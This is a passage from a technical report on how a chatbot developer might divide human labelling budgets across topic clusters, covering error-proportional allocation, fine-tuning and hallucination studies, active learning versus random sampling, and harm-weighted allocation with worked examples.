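Merging clusters doesn't change their combined number of labels, so common and obscure facts together get 7,273 either way. But if they form one cluster, the developer picks messages from it at random, and only about 2,080 of those labels go to obscure facts. A rule that allocates labels based on the model's mistakes needs clusters that separate easy questions from hard ones.

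### Mistakes that labels can remove

The number of mistakes in a cluster doesn't show how many of them labels would prevent. Because language models have flat learning curves, training labels should go to clusters almost in proportion to wₖaₖ, where aₖ reflects only the error that labels can remove. Error-proportional allocation uses the total error eₖ instead of aₖ. This gives the same allocation if labels can remove the same fraction of the error in every cluster, because the fraction then cancels out.

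Suppose instead that labels could remove half the mistakes in most clusters but only a tenth of those on obscure facts. Dividing the budget in proportion to removable mistakes would give about 2,690 labels to A, 3,230 to B, 1,940 to C, 2,140 to D and 13 to E. Obscure facts would lose almost two thirds of their labels, although they would still make up more than half of all mistakes.

### Missing facts and the habit of guessing

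A chatbot may give a false answer because it lacks a fact. It may also answer badly when it has the fact, or has some sign that it lacks it, for example by accepting a false assumption in the question or by guessing when it is unsure. Labels can change this behaviour across many questions at once, but each missing fact has to be taught separately.

Fine-tuning a model on questions it gets wrong can teach it the answers, but it can also make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 8,000 questions they could already answer and 8,000 they couldn't. After repeated passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered about 95% of the new questions correctly, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points, from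 a peak of 93% to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy on the other known facts held steady.

The damage was worst when the new subjects resembled ones the model already knew. The researchers invented cities by joining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which country each one was in. Accuracy on known facts about real places fell by 39 points with a million invented cities, but by at most 4 points when random codes replaced the names.

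Training the model on obscure facts could therefore harm its answers about common ones. In the running example, if it raised the error rate on common facts from 4% to 7%, it would have to remove a quarter of the mistakes on obscure facts just to break even. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of the damage by adding a penalty for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. The penalty cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points and hardly slowed the learning of new facts.

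Even without side effects, 5,455 labels could teach only a few thousand isolated facts, while users may ask about millions. The model may also be unable to use the facts it learns. Kaplan and colleagues tested new facts with the same questions they had used in training. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data, but 0% recall for new entities with uncommon names. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that a model that strongly prefers a wrong answer tends to be hard to correct, and proposes further training on text about the subject before fine-tuning.

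An annotator's correction, even an accurate one, may also teach the model to guess if it is full of details the model hasn't learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. An LLM split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The researchers asked the model they planned to train, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. About a fifth of the claims failed this test, and the LLM rewrote the answers without them.

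The researchers trained one model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of the first model's claims and 56% of the second's. But the second model declined to write about 252 of them, compared with 4 for the first, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The second model had learned no new facts about these people. Nearly all of its refusals were for people about whom the first model had made things up.

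A further experiment kept the requests and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. With only known claims, the model declined to write 214 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 52% of its claims. With half known and half unknown, it declined 13, and support fell to 40%. With only unknown claims, it declined 4, and support was 39%. The answers in the three training sets also differed somewhat in length, and Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one model. Still, the result counts against error-proportional allocation, which puts most labels on obscure facts, where human corrections are most likely to contain claims unknown to the model.

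When the model lacks a fact, a label that rewards admitting ignorance is probably more useful than one that supplies the answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to identify the questions a model can answer and train it to decline the others. The model may then decline too many questions or still make things up. On an instruction-following test, Becker and colleagues' model refused 30 of 541 requests, and most of those it refused were for creative writing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers a lighter remedy, which is to leave the training data as it is and add a small number of examples with known facts near the end of training.

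Training on comparisons between answers may improve a model's judgement more than training on written answers does. Becker and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on written answers, it declined 9 of the 500 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 31% of its claims. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it declined 200, and the supported share rose to 46%. Although it wrote fewer biographies, it made more supported claims in total, up from 4,638 to 5,230. On a broader set of subjects, however, the supported share didn't improve.

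These models are all small, and larger ones lack fewer facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most rare Wikipedia facts but often failed to recall them. Training may therefore be able to correct more of a large chatbot's false answers. To check, a developer could take a few dozen mistakes from each cluster and ask the model about the same facts in several other ways, as Becker and colleagues did. If the model sometimes gets a fact right, training might help it do so reliably, but if it never does, the money is probably better spent on a search tool than on labels. None of these studies used such a test to divide a budget, but it would give a rough idea of which errors training can fix.

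### Slice Tuner

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly extra labels reduce the error in each cluster and buy them where they help most. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) does this in rounds for image and census data, which it divides into "slices" such as shoes and shirts.

1. The system trains models on random portions of the existing data, from small to large, and records the loss on each slice. It fits a curve of the form aₖ · nₖ^(−bₖ) to the results. Training a separate series of models for every slice would be slow, so it takes the same percentage of all slices at once and reads every slice's loss from the same model. With ten slices, this cuts about 500 training runs to 50.

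2. It calculates the best way to spend the whole remaining budget. If slice k has sₖ examples and the developer buys dₖ more, the predicted total loss is Σ aₖ(sₖ + dₖ)^(−bₖ). The system minimises this sum plus a penalty for slices whose loss is above average. A setting called λ controls the size of the penalty, and prices can differ between slices.

3. It buys only part of that plan if the full purchase would change the balance of the data too much. Suppose two slices have 10 examples each and the plan is to buy 10 for one and 40 for the other. The larger slice would end up 2.5 times the size of the smaller. If the limit for this round is a ratio of 2, the system buys half of each amount, 5 and 20.

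4. It fits the curves again with the new data and repeats the process until the money runs out.

Refitting the curves matters because early ones can mislead. Tae and Whang started with 200 examples in each of ten slices of a clothing image collection, then acquired 6,000 more. When they acquired them all at once, 2,203 went to one slice and the average loss was 0.327. When they used four rounds, 1,239 went to that slice and the loss was 0.302. Using nine rounds lowered the loss only slightly further, to 0.300.

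Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with two baselines: buying the same number of examples for every slice, and topping up the smallest slices until all were the same size. The baselines were identical when the slices started at equal sizes. In that case, Slice Tuner's average loss was 1% to 4% lower on the four datasets, and the typical gap between a slice's loss and the average was 5% to 25% smaller. When learning curves are flat, even a small drop in loss can require a lot more data. On one dataset, the baselines needed 15% to 100% more budget to reach the same loss as Slice Tuner. Slice Tuner also had the lowest loss when the slices started at different sizes, and when they had only 30 examples each and the curves were noisy.

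In one experiment on ten slices of clothing data, three slices started with the highest losses. When the system aimed only to lower the average loss (λ = 0), it spent 52% of its budget on those three. When it also aimed to make the slices' losses more equal (λ = 10), it spent 79% on them. The losses did become more alike, but the average loss rose from 0.284 to 0.317. The worst slices deserved extra data, but beyond some point, spending on the other slices lowered the average loss more.

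The system would need changes for a chatbot. Its sum counts every slice equally, so a developer who cares about the average user should multiply each term by the cluster's traffic share. Tae and Whang dismissed buying examples in proportion to the original data, without testing it, because it leaves existing imbalances in place. For a language model with flat learning curves, that is the baseline the system should have to beat. They also set aside 500 labelled examples per slice to measure the losses and didn't count them against the budget. With 20 clusters, that would take 10,000 labels. Training a large language model dozens of times to fit the curves would also take far more compute than training the small classifiers in their tests.

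### Letting an LLM label first

People don't have to label everything in a cluster that needs attention. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had an LLM choose the better answer in each pair in a dataset, then had people correct its likely mistakes. To find those mistakes, they trained a reward model on the LLM's choices and scored the same pairs with it. If the reward model scores the chosen answer only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower, the choice clashes with the general pattern of the LLM's labels and may be wrong.

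The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful ones to human annotators. For the next round, it trains a new reward model on the LLM's most reliable labels and the corrected pairs, which are repeated several times to give them more influence. It leaves out many doubtful labels that nobody has checked. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

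Xu and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, which compares chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which compares summaries of online posts. GPT-4o agreed with the human preferences on 74.7% of HH-RLHF pairs and 78.8% of TL;DR pairs. When people labelled 6% and 7% of the pairs, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0% agreement, close to a model trained entirely on human labels. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred their answers to the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 52.5% when people labelled the same number of pairs chosen at random.

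But choosing doubtful pairs improved accuracy only slightly by itself. When the researchers neither repeated the corrected pairs nor left out the doubtful labels, accuracy rose over five rounds from 75.0% to 75.8% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 76.0% on TL;DR. The full method reached 87.7% and 83.7% in the same test. Much of its advantage over random selection may therefore come from cleaning the LLM's labels, which the random baseline did not do.

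The method also looks for the labelling model's mistakes, which can be in different clusters from the chatbot's. If the chatbot often gives bad tax advice but the labelling model can easily tell a better answer from a worse one, tax needs few human labels. Poetry could get many human labels even though the chatbot writes it well, because two good poems may be hard to rank. And if the labelling model consistently prefers the same wrong answer about a medicine, the reward model will learn that preference, and the score gap will wrongly suggest that the label is correct. Xu and colleagues guard against broad misunderstandings by having people check a small sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, too little to reveal a problem in a small cluster.

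### Finding mistakes without labels

Relying on user complaints to find where a chatbot errs would miss most of its mistakes, according to Potts and Sudhof (2026) in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. Users gave a clear sign of the problem in 12% of the failures, a mixed sign in 9%, and no sign in the remaining 79%. Many of the users who gave no sign just left, while others accepted a confident wrong answer or an answer to a slightly different question from the one they had asked.

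Some failures drew no complaint because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later chance to complain. In longer conversations, users still gave no sign of 50% of the failures. AI models did all the labelling, and although two of them agreed on 94% of cases, that doesn't show that people would have agreed with them.

When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to more recent models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newest. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this is weak evidence about how today's users react, because no users were there to reply to the new answers.

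Users stay silent about bad answers more often in some clusters than in others, which makes their silence matter more when dividing a budget. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where broken code tends to be easy to notice and many users are experts. Suppose users in the running example complained about half of the bad answers on writing but only one in twenty on obscure facts, which they can't easily check. A million messages would then bring 5,000 complaints about writing and 1,800 about obscure facts. Dividing labels by complaints would therefore give more of them to writing, although the obscure facts cluster has 3.6 times as many mistakes.

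Complaints are more useful for explaining what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 answers from real conversations in which the user had objected to the answer or rephrased the question. Seeing the user's reaction raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers had already removed about half of the reactions because they expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan, that wouldn't apply to other users.

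These gains may be overstated. An AI judge counted a problem as resolved if the new answer addressed the user's reaction, which favours a model that has seen that reaction, and a human check of the judge's verdicts on real conversations found only weak agreement. In a cleaner test, the researchers inserted a known error into answers to difficult questions, mostly on coding and mathematics. Feedback that explained the error raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped. None of this involved training, so it is still unclear how much a model would learn from the same reactions.

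The study also shows a weakness in using an LLM to look for mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real conversations in which only the rewrite that used feedback had solved the problem, then asked a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrite was better. It chose the right one in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. In the tests with inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash as a judge chose correctly 72% of the time on problems it couldn't fix by itself and 88% on problems it could. A chatbot developer who uses a similar model as the judge will probably miss many of the mistakes that most need a person.

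Companies combine these signals anyway, because they can't read everything. In *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for conference visitors. Staff tested it and marked bad answers with a thumbs-down, and specialists reviewed 624 conversations using these marks. Only 188 contained a problem that still needed fixing. In a separate check of how the assistant reworded users' questions, an AI judge passed most of 1,500 cases and left 276 for people. Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors the judge let through. The team repaired the assistant by changing its instructions and adding missing information to its documents. When a fact is missing, this is often cheaper than training.

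Sorting a model's mistakes by cause can show which ones labels might remove. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had an LLM compare each wrong answer with a reference or with other models' correct answers, find the first serious error and give it a short name. The LLM then grouped the names from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models into 17 broader types, including factual errors, faulty logic, miscounting and leaving out something the user had asked for. On three difficult exams meant largely to test reasoning, about 44% of the errors were mainly something other than faulty reasoning, such as slips in arithmetic.

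A topic label such as "obscure facts" can hide the same variety of mistakes. If half of the mistakes in that cluster are omissions or misread questions, the cluster has more removable error than its label suggests. Sorting mistakes by type requires enough of them, though. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about 90 mistakes on obscure facts but only about six on writing help.

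## Does choosing examples by active learning beat random sampling?

Active learning uses an algorithm to choose which examples people label, usually those predicted to improve the model most. In some tests on language models, it needed only a fraction of the labels that random sampling did, but several standard active learning methods did worse than random sampling. Most of the successes came from choosing which two answers to compare, which doesn't affect how many labels each cluster gets. Almost all of the tests used models in place of human annotators. The tests give some reason to expect active learning to get more out of a cluster's labels, but little evidence that it can decide how many labels the cluster should have.

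### How an algorithm picks examples

The simplest way to choose examples is by the model's uncertainty. Suppose a reward model predicts with 95% confidence which of two poems people will prefer, but with only 52% confidence which of two explanations of a tax rule they will prefer. The algorithm sends the tax explanations to annotators. However, a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model has learned too little about tax, which more labels would fix, or that the two answers are equally good, in which case annotators will split about evenly however many labels are collected.

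Disagreement among several models helps to tell these cases apart. If five reward models estimate the chance that people prefer the first answer at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, most of them must be wrong, and training on a label for that pair is likely to improve them. If all five estimate it at 50%, people probably prefer each answer about equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the main idea of active learning as reducing the kind of uncertainty that more labels can remove.

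In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement among 100 small networks that shared one large reward model. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them would reveal almost nothing. It was highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

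Neither signal prevents repetition. If a hundred users ask the same riddle and the model's prediction for it is uncertain, the algorithm may pick all hundred queries. A diversity rule favours queries whose embeddings are far from those of queries people have already labelled.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty with diversity. It computes each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model, and gives the example a lower score if earlier labels already cover that direction. In a simplified version where every example starts with a score of 1, labelling the riddle once cuts its copies' scores to 1/2, and labelling it ten times cuts them to 1/11. An unrelated query keeps its score of 1.

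Gradient-based scores can accidentally favour clusters of short texts, because longer texts tend to produce smaller gradients. Lin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling all gradients to the same size. Without that step, a chatbot developer could collect many labels for one-line facts and few for long medical answers, even if the medical labels would improve the model more.

### Cluster, prompt or pair?

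An active learning algorithm can choose a cluster such as health, a prompt within that cluster, or a pair of answers to that prompt, and papers often mix these choices. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm only chooses the pair. It generates 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and picks the pair with the most disagreement. Because it uses every prompt once, a cluster with 8% of the prompts always gets 8% of the labels. A developer could combine this method with any of the rules for dividing a budget across clusters.

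Lin and colleagues' algorithm chooses the prompt and the pair together, so each cluster's share of the labels depends on the scores. RLTHF sends people the comparisons that an LLM has probably labelled wrongly, which also changes the clusters' shares without setting them directly.

### Clusters as slot machines

An algorithm can choose clusters directly by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts and has to find the best ones while playing. Each cluster is an arm, and examining one of its examples is a play.

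*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to search a large pool of training examples for those most useful for a particular test. It scores an example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of a few sample questions. Scoring the whole pool takes a lot of computing, so the algorithm scores only part of it.

1. It sorts the pool into 150 clusters of examples with similar gradients.

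2. It spends 5% of the computing budget on examples from all clusters, in proportion to their size.

3. It adds each cluster's average score to the standard deviation of its scores, which gives an upper estimate of the cluster's value. It scores another example from the cluster with the highest upper estimate, updates that estimate and repeats the step until the budget runs out.

4. It keeps the highest-scoring examples for training.

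A cluster with an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06 therefore beats one with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The first cluster's typical example is worse, but it is more likely to contain a few excellent ones.

With enough compute to score a fifth of the pool, the algorithm found 69% to 94% of the most useful examples for each of four tests. Picking a cluster at random each time found 19% to 26%, and spending the whole budget in proportion to cluster size also did very badly. Llama 2 models trained on the algorithm's selections averaged 36.8% and 37.6% on the four tests, depending on how the researchers calculated the scores. Scoring the whole pool gave 36.3% and 38.0%, and training on random examples gave 32.5%.

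These savings are in computation, not human labels, because every example in the pool already had an answer. Getting a human label takes much longer, and the developer can't see what the model learned from it until after training.

The rule could also allocate human labels badly if a developer used it unchanged. Suppose each mistake found in the running example counts as a reward of 1. The first 500 labels, divided in proportion to traffic, would include about 60 on obscure facts and probably none on suicide and self-harm. The upper estimate for obscure facts would be about 0.76, compared with 0.40 for health and 0.16 for writing. Nearly all of the other 9,500 labels would go to obscure facts, because the chance of finding another mistake there hardly falls as labels accumulate. A bandit for human labels needs rewards that shrink as labels accumulate, such as the gain in precision that TS-Neyman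 uses.

### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found large benefits from actively choosing which pairs of answers to compare. They had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts and used an ensemble of reward models to predict each answer's quality. A rule then chose two answers per prompt, and an LLM judged which was better.

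The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model. They also used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the untrained model, averaged over four tests for the chatbot and measured on one test for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the chatbot and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

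| How the rule chose two answers | Gain: chatbot | Gain: reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small model from the same family | 13.7 | 10.0 |

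The two rules that selected for a large gap in quality did well on both measures. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 chosen at random. The more traditional rules, which favor uncertain comparisons or strong answers, produced worse chatbots than random sampling.

Much of the chatbot's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an LLM compares answers. Without that test, the best-and-worst rule still had a clear advantage, gaining 8.3 points compared with 3.6 for random choice. Random pairs also did better with two other training methods, though they needed large datasets.

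The rule in the last row of the table uses no labels and always treats the large model's answer as better, yet it produced the best chatbot. This raises doubts about what the labels contributed. When an algorithm picks answers that are predicted to differ greatly in quality, annotators may mostly confirm the prediction. However, the reward model trained on these unlabelled pairs was poor.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active learning over random sampling in online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing the answers that a judge compares. Their active method first chose the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. An answer's implied reward depends on how much training has raised or lowered the model's probability of writing it.

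| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm chose | A pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| Source of the answers | 30 models | The model in training |
| Size of the trained model | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Annotator | An LLM | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Main measure | Standard tests | Win rate over the starting model |

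Random sampling had a higher average win rate than active learning in 17 of Oh and colleagues' 27 comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random sampling and 49.0% after active learning. Each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active learning and 9 seconds with random sampling.

That extra time matters a lot when a model supplies the labels almost for free, but it would matter much less with human annotators. The difference is under three minutes on one chip, and a person can easily take that long to read and compare two long answers. If active selection saved even a few human labels per cycle, the savings would probably cover the cost of the extra computing.

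Active selection sometimes prevented models from collapsing, but not reliably. In one harmlessness experiment, Google's small Gemma-2B model lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy on general tests with random selection, though results varied widely between runs. With active selection, its accuracy didn't change. But on a general set of instructions, a Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

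### Why do the results differ?

Choosing pairs with large gaps can't be the whole explanation, because both active methods did that. But they measured the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model that learned from each batch of labels. The other method used DPO's implied reward, which compares the model in training with its starting version. The two are identical at the beginning, so every gap is zero and the first choices of pairs are arbitrary.

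The pool of answers probably matters more. Thirty models of very different sizes write some good answers and some terrible ones, so a selection rule can find pairs with large differences in quality. Several answers from one model are usually closer in quality. Oh and colleagues suggest that these answers are already relevant enough for the model to learn well from a random pair.

Active selection can help even without a varied pool. Asghari and colleagues chose among 16 answers from a single 9-billion-parameter model, and with fewer than 20,000 comparisons they matched the results of 200,000 under the ordinary method. Part of that gain came from updating the chatbot after every batch instead of collecting all the comparisons first, but active selection still beat random pairs when both used the same kind of updates. The researchers also forecast a thousandfold saving at a million labels,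 but they did so by extending the fitted curves far beyond their data.

Asghari and colleagues' rule also resembles the "most uncertain comparison" rule that did badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The training method may explain the different results. In DPO, the chatbot learns to imitate one answer in the pair and avoid the other, so two similar or two bad answers are poor training data. Asghari and colleagues instead used the comparisons to improve a reward model, which then scored other answers for the chatbot to learn from. A comparison can improve a reward model even if neither answer is worth imitating.

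*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) is another example of how much the setting matters. Its best method compared two answers that might each be the best, but the same kind of rule did worse than random choice in the table. In the 2024 experiments, only the reward model learned from the comparisons, while the chatbot stayed fixed.

The strength of the starting model is a less convincing explanation. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models already know so much that the choice of training pairs hardly matters. In their tests, active learning most clearly helped Gemma-2B, an older and weaker model. But Melikidze and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both reported large gains on models bigger than any Oh and colleagues used. None of the three studies tested a model close to the size of today's leading chatbots.

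The evaluator can distort the results. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero, yet a reward model scored these empty answers above the original model's more than 70% of the time. But random selection also beat active learning with the GPT-5 judges, where general accuracy hardly changed, so bad judging doesn't explain away the negative result. The pool of answers and the way the chatbot learns from them remain the most plausible causes, but no experiment has varied them separately.

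### Choosing prompts, and using real people

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, provide better evidence for choosing prompts. They trained models on mathematics problems, using the correct answer for 20% of the problems and the model's most common answer for others. Performance collapsed when they chose the 20% at random or by the spread of the model's answers, but not when they chose the problems where the correct answer would change the training signal most.

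Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer three times out of four. If the fourth answer is right, a correct label reverses the training signal, so that it rewards the right answer instead of the three wrong ones. If the fourth answer is also wrong, the label only cancels the signal. By the researchers' measure, the label is worth twice as much in the first case. This supports using training labels on questions that a model sometimes gets right.

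The calculation requires the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers to predict how useful a label would be, and this practical version also beat training without any correct answers. But the result may not carry over to most requests for writing or advice, which don't have one right answer as a mathematics problem does.

Tests with human labels are rare and less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on simulated control tasks, such as moving through a maze. With preferences from crowdworkers, none of the active methods beat its random version, and no method learned the preferences well. These tasks have little in common with chatbot answers, but the result suggests that gains with artificial judges may not carry over to people. *Reassessing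 Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-technology researchers and practitioners, found that uncertain savings are still one of the main obstacles to using active learning, as they were more than 15 years ago.

### What theory promises

In theory, active learning can always save labels. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the main term in the number of labels needed is smaller for the best active method than for random sampling, even if no available model could be perfect. That term falls in proportion to the error rate of the best available model, so the saving is smaller for tasks where even that model would often disagree with annotators, such as choosing between two decent answers. The proof also applies to an ideal algorithm, not the shortcuts researchers use on language models.

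*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) shows how active learning can save labels when the aim is to predict which answer people prefer in every pair. Its method stops labelling a pair once the better answer can be identified with confidence, even if the size of the difference is still uncertain. It spends the remaining labels on pairs that could still go either way.

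Suppose there are d unrelated kinds of comparison. One is a near-tie with a small difference in quality, ε, and the others have clear winners. Reducing uncertainty equally everywhere takes about d/ε² labels, while concentrating labels on the near-tie takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This advice to label near-ties serves a different aim from the large gaps that succeeded in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Near-ties help a reward model get every comparison right, while large gaps give a chatbot a clear example to follow. But getting every comparison right may not be worth the cost. At ε = 0.1, people would choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a chatbot that picked the wrong one would disappoint few users. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate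 reward model affects the final chatbot.

Their theory also assumes that a fixed list of features can explain people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that researchers haven't fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks.

Rules for choosing which items to compare can help to rank a small set. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgements of 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best rule worked in rounds, pairing the items whose comparison was hardest to predict. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than this rule did with fewer than 2,500, so the rule saved about 86% of the comparisons. But with 2,500 comparisons, each item appears about 50 times. That could suit a developer ranking versions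 of a chatbot, but an individual answer usually appears in only one or two comparisons.

### Why a plain average of the labels is wrong

Queries chosen by active learning don't represent the traffic, so the plain average of their labels is a biased estimate of the error rate. Weighting each cluster by its traffic share doesn't remove the bias, because that method requires random sampling within each cluster.

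Suppose the chatbot in the running example is unsure about a fifth of the obscure-fact questions and gets 70% of those wrong. It is confident about the rest and gets 20% of them wrong, so its error rate for the cluster is 30%. An algorithm picks 1,000 unsure questions and 200 confident ones. Annotators find 740 mistakes in the 1,200 answers, or 62%. If the developer uses 62% as the cluster's error rate, the estimated error rate for all traffic rises from 6.6% to 10.4%.

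Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate by dividing each label by its chance of selection. A million messages include 24,000 unsure questions on obscure facts and 96,000 confident ones. With 1,000 labels on the unsure questions and 200 on the confident ones, each unsure label represents 24 messages and each confident label represents 480. The labels include 700 mistakes on unsure questions and 40 on confident ones, so the weighted total is 700 × 24 + 40 × 480 = 36,000 mistakes, or 30% of the cluster. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) bases a learning method for yes-or-no classifiers on this kind of correction.

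The correction fails if the algorithm selects only the questions it is most unsure about. Questions it is confident about then have no chance of being labeled, and no weight can make up for the mistakes among them. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest picking a question at random some of the time, so that every question has a chance of being labeled.

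They also show that simple weights are slightly wrong when an algorithm picks messages one at a time, because each pick removes a message from the pool. If it picks M messages from a pool of N, and the m-th pick had probability q, the correct weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1)

When every remaining message is equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. If a developer is picking 10,000 messages from a million, an early pick with ten times the average chance of being picked gets a weight of about 0.11, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets about 9.9. A few mistakes with such large weights can make the estimate very imprecise, so a developer who wants to measure the chatbot shouldn't let any message's chance become too small.

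Training doesn't always need this correction. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped simple models such as linear regression but could make neural networks worse. In a large network, each example mostly affects answers to similar inputs, so labelling too many hard questions does little harm to its answers on other questions. The bias can even help the network generalise.

Actively chosen labels may also be less useful for the next model. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that even a weighted sample covers some kinds of example in more detail than a random sample would, and others in less. Lin and colleagues found that different language models need different preference data. A developer who replaces the chatbot after a few months may have many labels on questions the new one answers well and few on those it gets wrong.

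## How should the severity of harm change the division?

If a developer weights each mistake by the harm it does, a few sensitive subjects get most of the budget. In the running example, health and suicide together get about 6,900 of the 10,000 labels, compared with 800 under proportional allocation. This can make an estimate of total harm far more precise. But the division depends on harm weights that the developer can't get from labelling, and even psychiatrists disagree about how harmful an answer is. Dangerous conversations are also so rare that the developer needs a classifier to find them. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will flag more harmless messages than dangerous ones.

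### Expected harm

A cluster's expected harm is its traffic share times its error rate times its harm weight, wₖeₖhₖ. Dividing the labels in proportion to it gives

nₖ = n · wₖeₖhₖ / Σ wⱼeⱼhⱼ

If every harm weight is 1, this is the same as error-proportional allocation. The unit of harm in the table is one clumsy email, and the failures in 1,000 average messages do as much harm as 303 clumsy emails. The last two columns show the best divisions for measuring total harm and for training.

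| Cluster | Harm per 1,000 messages | Proportional | Expected harm | Measuring total harm | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 10 | 5,000 | 330 | 808 | 1,634 |
| B. Common facts | 12 | 3,000 | 396 | 679 | 1,004 |
| C. Obscure facts | 72 | 1,200 | 2,376 | 1,270 | 812 |
| D. Health and medication | 159 | 795 | 5,248 | 5,510 | 4,916 |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 5 | 1,650 | 1,733 | 1,634 |
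| Variance × n of total harm | | 47.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

A failure in cluster E is 50 times as bad as one in cluster D (health), but cluster D still gets three times as many labels because it has 159 times the traffic. Weighting mistakes by severity instead of counting them equally reduces the share of labels for obscure facts from more than half to less than a quarter.

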